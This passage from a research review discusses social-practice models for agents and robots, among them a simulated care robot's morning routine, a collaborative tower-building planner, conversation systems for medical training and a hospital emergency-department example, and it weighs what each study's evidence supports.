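- Shaking wakes him but leaves him in a bad mood.
- Daylight wakes him after a delay and leaves him in a good mood.
- Once awake, he takes his pills.
- When the robot starts reading the newspaper, he joins in. He reads for 40 units of simulated time if he is in a good mood and for 20 if he is in a bad one.

A third agent, the "ticker", only moves the clock forward. At each step of the simulation, all three agents complete one reasoning cycle.

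Cranefield and Dignum deliberately made the timing difficult by including a delayed effect, actions that take time and a shared activity. A robot that only tracked its own actions would open the curtains and go straight on to the coffee while the man was still asleep.

Without the practice, the robot starts with two goals, to have the man awake and to have him mentally stimulated. It can hold both at once because its first plan for stimulating him only waits until he is awake and then fails by design, which makes the robot try the next plan.

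In the simulation, the robot says "Good morning sleepyhead!" but the man does not wake, so it shakes him and never opens the curtains. After the Mozart, the robot starts reading the newspaper. The man joins in, and when he stops after 20 units, the robot stops too. Neither of the robot's two goals involves coffee.

| | Without the practice | With the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Waking him | Talks to him, then shakes him | Opens the curtains |
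| His mood | Bad | Good |
| Before the newspaper | Plays Mozart | Serves pod coffee and waits until he has taken his pills |
| Time he spends reading | 20 units | 40 units |

The reading times in the table follow from the man's rules. In the chapter, Cranefield and Dignum give the outcome only in words. The rules they describe have no random element, so further runs would add little.

### What the comparison can support

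Cranefield and Dignum concede that they designed the scenario so that the robot would do better with the practice. They say the test still validates the meta-deliberation plan and the metainterpreter. This claim is reasonable, because the routine would have stalled if the software had failed to wait for the light to work, notice that the man had taken his pills, both make and serve the coffee, or start the shared reading.

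The test does not show that the man's better morning required a social practice. If the programmer had listed the curtains first among the waking plans, the man would have read for 40 units with the ordinary robot too, after some Mozart. The practice also puts coffee and pills before the newspaper, which this change would not do. But in the rules Cranefield and Dignum describe, coffee affects neither the man's mood nor how long he reads, so this part of the practice could not improve the result.

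Cranefield and Dignum's argument for social practices depends on mornings being different, such as the one when the man's family is due to visit. Testing that argument would require at least two kinds of morning, a practice for each, and a robot that could tell which kind it was in. The simulation has only one kind of morning, for which a fixed order of actions is enough. Nothing goes wrong in the simulation either, so it cannot show what the robot does when an expected action fails.

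Cranefield and Dignum acknowledge that their test falls well short of establishing their larger claims. They expect practices to make agents more scalable and robust because the programmer can deal with the context of an interaction separately from the plans for acting within it, but they say these properties are hard to prove or evaluate directly. They also say they have not really given the agent new abilities, since they wrote the meta-deliberation cycle in ordinary Jason rules and plans. A patient programmer could therefore make a Jason agent behave the same way without practices, so a useful comparison has to consider how hard each program is to write as well as how the robots behave.

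They say that such an evaluation would need complex, changing scenarios where the agent deals with several people and other agents in different roles, and outside events interfere. It should show that the programs stay modular, limited in complexity and robust. Ideally, somebody would also program Jason agents for the same scenarios without social practices. Even then, they note, a critic could call the comparison unfair unless the programmers had the same background, worked from the same information and had their time measured.

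This list does not include people's trust in the robot, although Cranefield and Dignum argued against protocols partly because trust is lost when an interaction breaks down. That trust could not be measured by recording how long the programmers worked. As first steps, Cranefield and Dignum planned more complex scenarios for robots in physical surroundings.

### A planner that takes turns

An earlier project comes closer to testing whether practices reduce how much an agent has to reason about. In *Planning for Human-Agent collaboration using Social Practices*, Miller, Dignum and Dignum (2018) set a robot the task of building a tower with a person. Each has some cubes within reach, and together they have to stack four and put a pyramid on top. Either can pick up a block, put it on the table or the tower, hand it over, steady the tower, or ask the other to do something.

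The robot's planner works out a policy, which specifies the robot's action in each situation that may arise. The policy covers only the robot's actions, and the planner has to allow for the person doing something else. In the planner's model, each action has conditions, a cost, and a list of the facts it makes true or false. The planner looks for a policy with a low total cost. Miller and colleagues translated two elements of a social practice into this form.

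The planner treats norms as costs. Each norm has a condition and a penalty for breaking it, and the planner replaces every action the norm covers with two versions, one that respects the norm and one that breaks it at a higher cost. If stacking a block costs 1 and stacking it out of turn costs 6, the robot will normally wait, but it may go ahead if waiting would add more than 5 to the cost of the rest of the plan. The experiment used two norms. The robot should take turns, to promote politeness, and leave the pyramid to the person, to promote a sense of achievement. Cranefield and Dignum's program for the care robot leaves norms out.

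The planner uses landmarks to limit when the robot can do things. It sorts actions into those allowed only before the landmark, only after it, or at any time. In the experiment, the landmark was a table with no block on top of another. The builders could only take stacks apart until they reached it, and could only build afterward. Miller and colleagues chose this rule knowing that it can be wasteful, since some blocks may already be in the right place. They remark that people simplify their planning in the same way.

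They compared three versions: the two norms alone, the two norms plus the landmark, and a baseline with no social practice, in which the robot planned for every contingency. The practices made planning faster. With two builders, turn-taking halves the options at each choice point. Over six moves, this would leave a search that tried every sequence with one sixty-fourth as many to try. The landmark also made planning simpler, but it made plans longer, because the other two versions could leave correctly placed blocks where they were.

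This is better evidence for scalability than the care robot, because Miller and colleagues gave the baseline the same task and measured the planning itself. But the saving depends on the person's cooperation. If the person stacks two blocks in a row, the robot may have to plan again, though Miller and colleagues found replanning was also faster.

The reduction in search does not carry over directly to a BDI agent, which looks up ready-made plans instead of searching for them. Cranefield and Dignum make a similar distinction between the two projects, noting that the planner existed only to solve the problem it was given, whereas their robot has its own goals and plans.

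Miller and colleagues also conclude that the plans are more robust and that people will accept them more readily because they follow familiar patterns. They measured planning time, policy size and plan length, which do not test either claim, and left experiments with people to future work.

### Conversations for training doctors

Several other projects use social practices to manage conversations. *Social Practices for Social Driven Conversations in Serious Games* (Augello, Gentile and Dignum, 2022), first presented at a conference in 2015, describes the design of a system for training doctors to communicate. The system builds on *Communicate!*, an existing training game, and its software for managing conversations.

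The design has two layers. Drools, a system for running if-then rules, handles the plan pattern and so tracks which phase the conversation has reached, while a chatbot handles the exchanges within each phase. Cranefield and Dignum say that this is, in the abstract, the same as their own design, in which one part of the program follows the practice and another acts within it. They consider it limited because it is tied to a particular dialogue, whereas a care robot has to make coffee as well as talk.

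The dialogue system goes further than the care robot in how it chooses a practice. Augello and colleagues recognised that choosing the right practice for a situation is difficult, and they used a probabilistic model to do it. Cranefield and Dignum's robot takes the first practice whose conditions hold, whereas a probabilistic choice could take account of how well each one fits. Augello and colleagues describe this as a step towards a full agent built on social practices, and their summary of the work gives no results with trainee doctors.

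Dignum's group at Umeå returned to medical training in a joint project with Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. According to AI4Europe's *socially aware interactions*, a project page on a European platform for AI research, the project started from Dialogue Trainer, a tool for writing simple, directed conversations in which medical students practise with a patient. In that tool, the social context is known only to the dialogue's writer. The researchers wanted an agent that could reason about the context and choose its replies based on practices, identities, values or norms defined by an author.

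The researchers produced a Python prototype that combines social practices with Cognitive Social Frames, another model of social context. Authors write the scenarios in Twine, a popular tool for making interactive stories. This helps with the practical question of who will write the practices down, which the Jason program does not address. A teacher of medicine can learn Twine much more easily than an agent programming language. The project page lists the prototype and a submitted workshop paper, but no trial with students.

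Such a trial would not be hard to arrange. A comparison like the one Al Owayyed and colleagues ran with their simulated child could show whether people notice when an agent follows a practice.

### An emergency department

In *Querying Social Practices in Hospital Context*, Larsen, Dignum and colleagues (2018) instead used social practices to try to describe how hospital staff really work, so that managers could predict the effects of changing the rules.

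In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a man comes to the emergency department with a very bad headache. He is not critically ill, but the doctor fears that he may get worse and wants a specialist's opinion. A junior doctor files a request through the official channels and waits. A senior doctor telephones a specialist, who comes at once and keeps a regular patient waiting. She can do this because she knows from experience that some specialist usually has an appointment with a patient who is doing fine. Larsen and colleagues do not consider either approach clearly better, because each leaves one patient satisfied and another dissatisfied.

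The plan pattern covers both approaches:

```
arrive ; checkup ; (get opinion + (request opinion ; wait ; get opinion))
```

The plus sign marks the choice between them. The formal description also includes two norms for junior doctors, who must put acute patients first and are not allowed to give a diagnosis. Under "meaning", Larsen and colleagues record that the patient is at the consultation for a diagnosis, while the junior doctor is also there to learn. The general practice has more specific versions, which depend on the doctor's seniority and on what the local culture expects when a regular patient's appointment is delayed. The hospital may let that patient wait, offer another day or pay compensation.

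The description is meant to help answer questions such as how long acute patients will wait on average, or what senior doctors will do if specialists have to see acute patients first. Larsen and colleagues considered such questions hard to answer by analysis, so they proposed to simulate the staff as agents that follow the practices, and to list possible outcomes with the likelihood of each. They expected the answers to be accurate enough to use, but they had not yet built the simulation, which they named as the next step. The organisation that runs the hospitals in the Danish capital region was a partner in the project, so real waiting times might have been available to check the predictions.

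Their example also raises a difficulty for the care robot. Two doctors in the same department follow different versions of a practice with the same patient, and the junior doctor does not know that the other version exists. A robot that learned a care home's routine from its written procedures would likewise not know about any other versions.

### Physical robots

A simulated robot learns from its software that the man is awake, but a real robot has to see it. *On the Pertinence of Social Practices for Social Robotics* (2018), by Dignum and six colleagues, proposed that practices could help robots in such settings, but reported no experiment. A robot that knows which practice it is in also knows its own role and the roles of the people around it, so it knows which behaviour is appropriate.

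Dignum later suggested that practices could also guide what a robot looks for. Someone who walks into a shop expects a salesperson and looks for one, and a speaker who enters a lecture room looks for the projector and a cable. A robot in the middle of the morning routine could look for the cup and the newspaper and ignore most of the room. Dignum's list of future work includes efficient ways to match what a robot senses to the parts of a practice. If a robot has chosen the wrong practice, this selective attention could make it overlook evidence of its mistake.

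In the same 2022 paper, Dignum calls the work to implement these ideas "very preliminary", citing the training dialogues and the proposal for social robots. He also cites the planner, but not the Jason program that he and Cranefield published three years earlier.

Dignum's group tried the idea on Pepper, a humanoid robot made for interacting with people, in a small project with Alessandro Saffiotti of Örebro University. AI4Europe says the project aimed to find the practical obstacles to using social practices in robotics by exploring a simple scenario, and mentions getting coffee as an example of a practice. Its description does not identify the obstacles, report any results or mention any participants.
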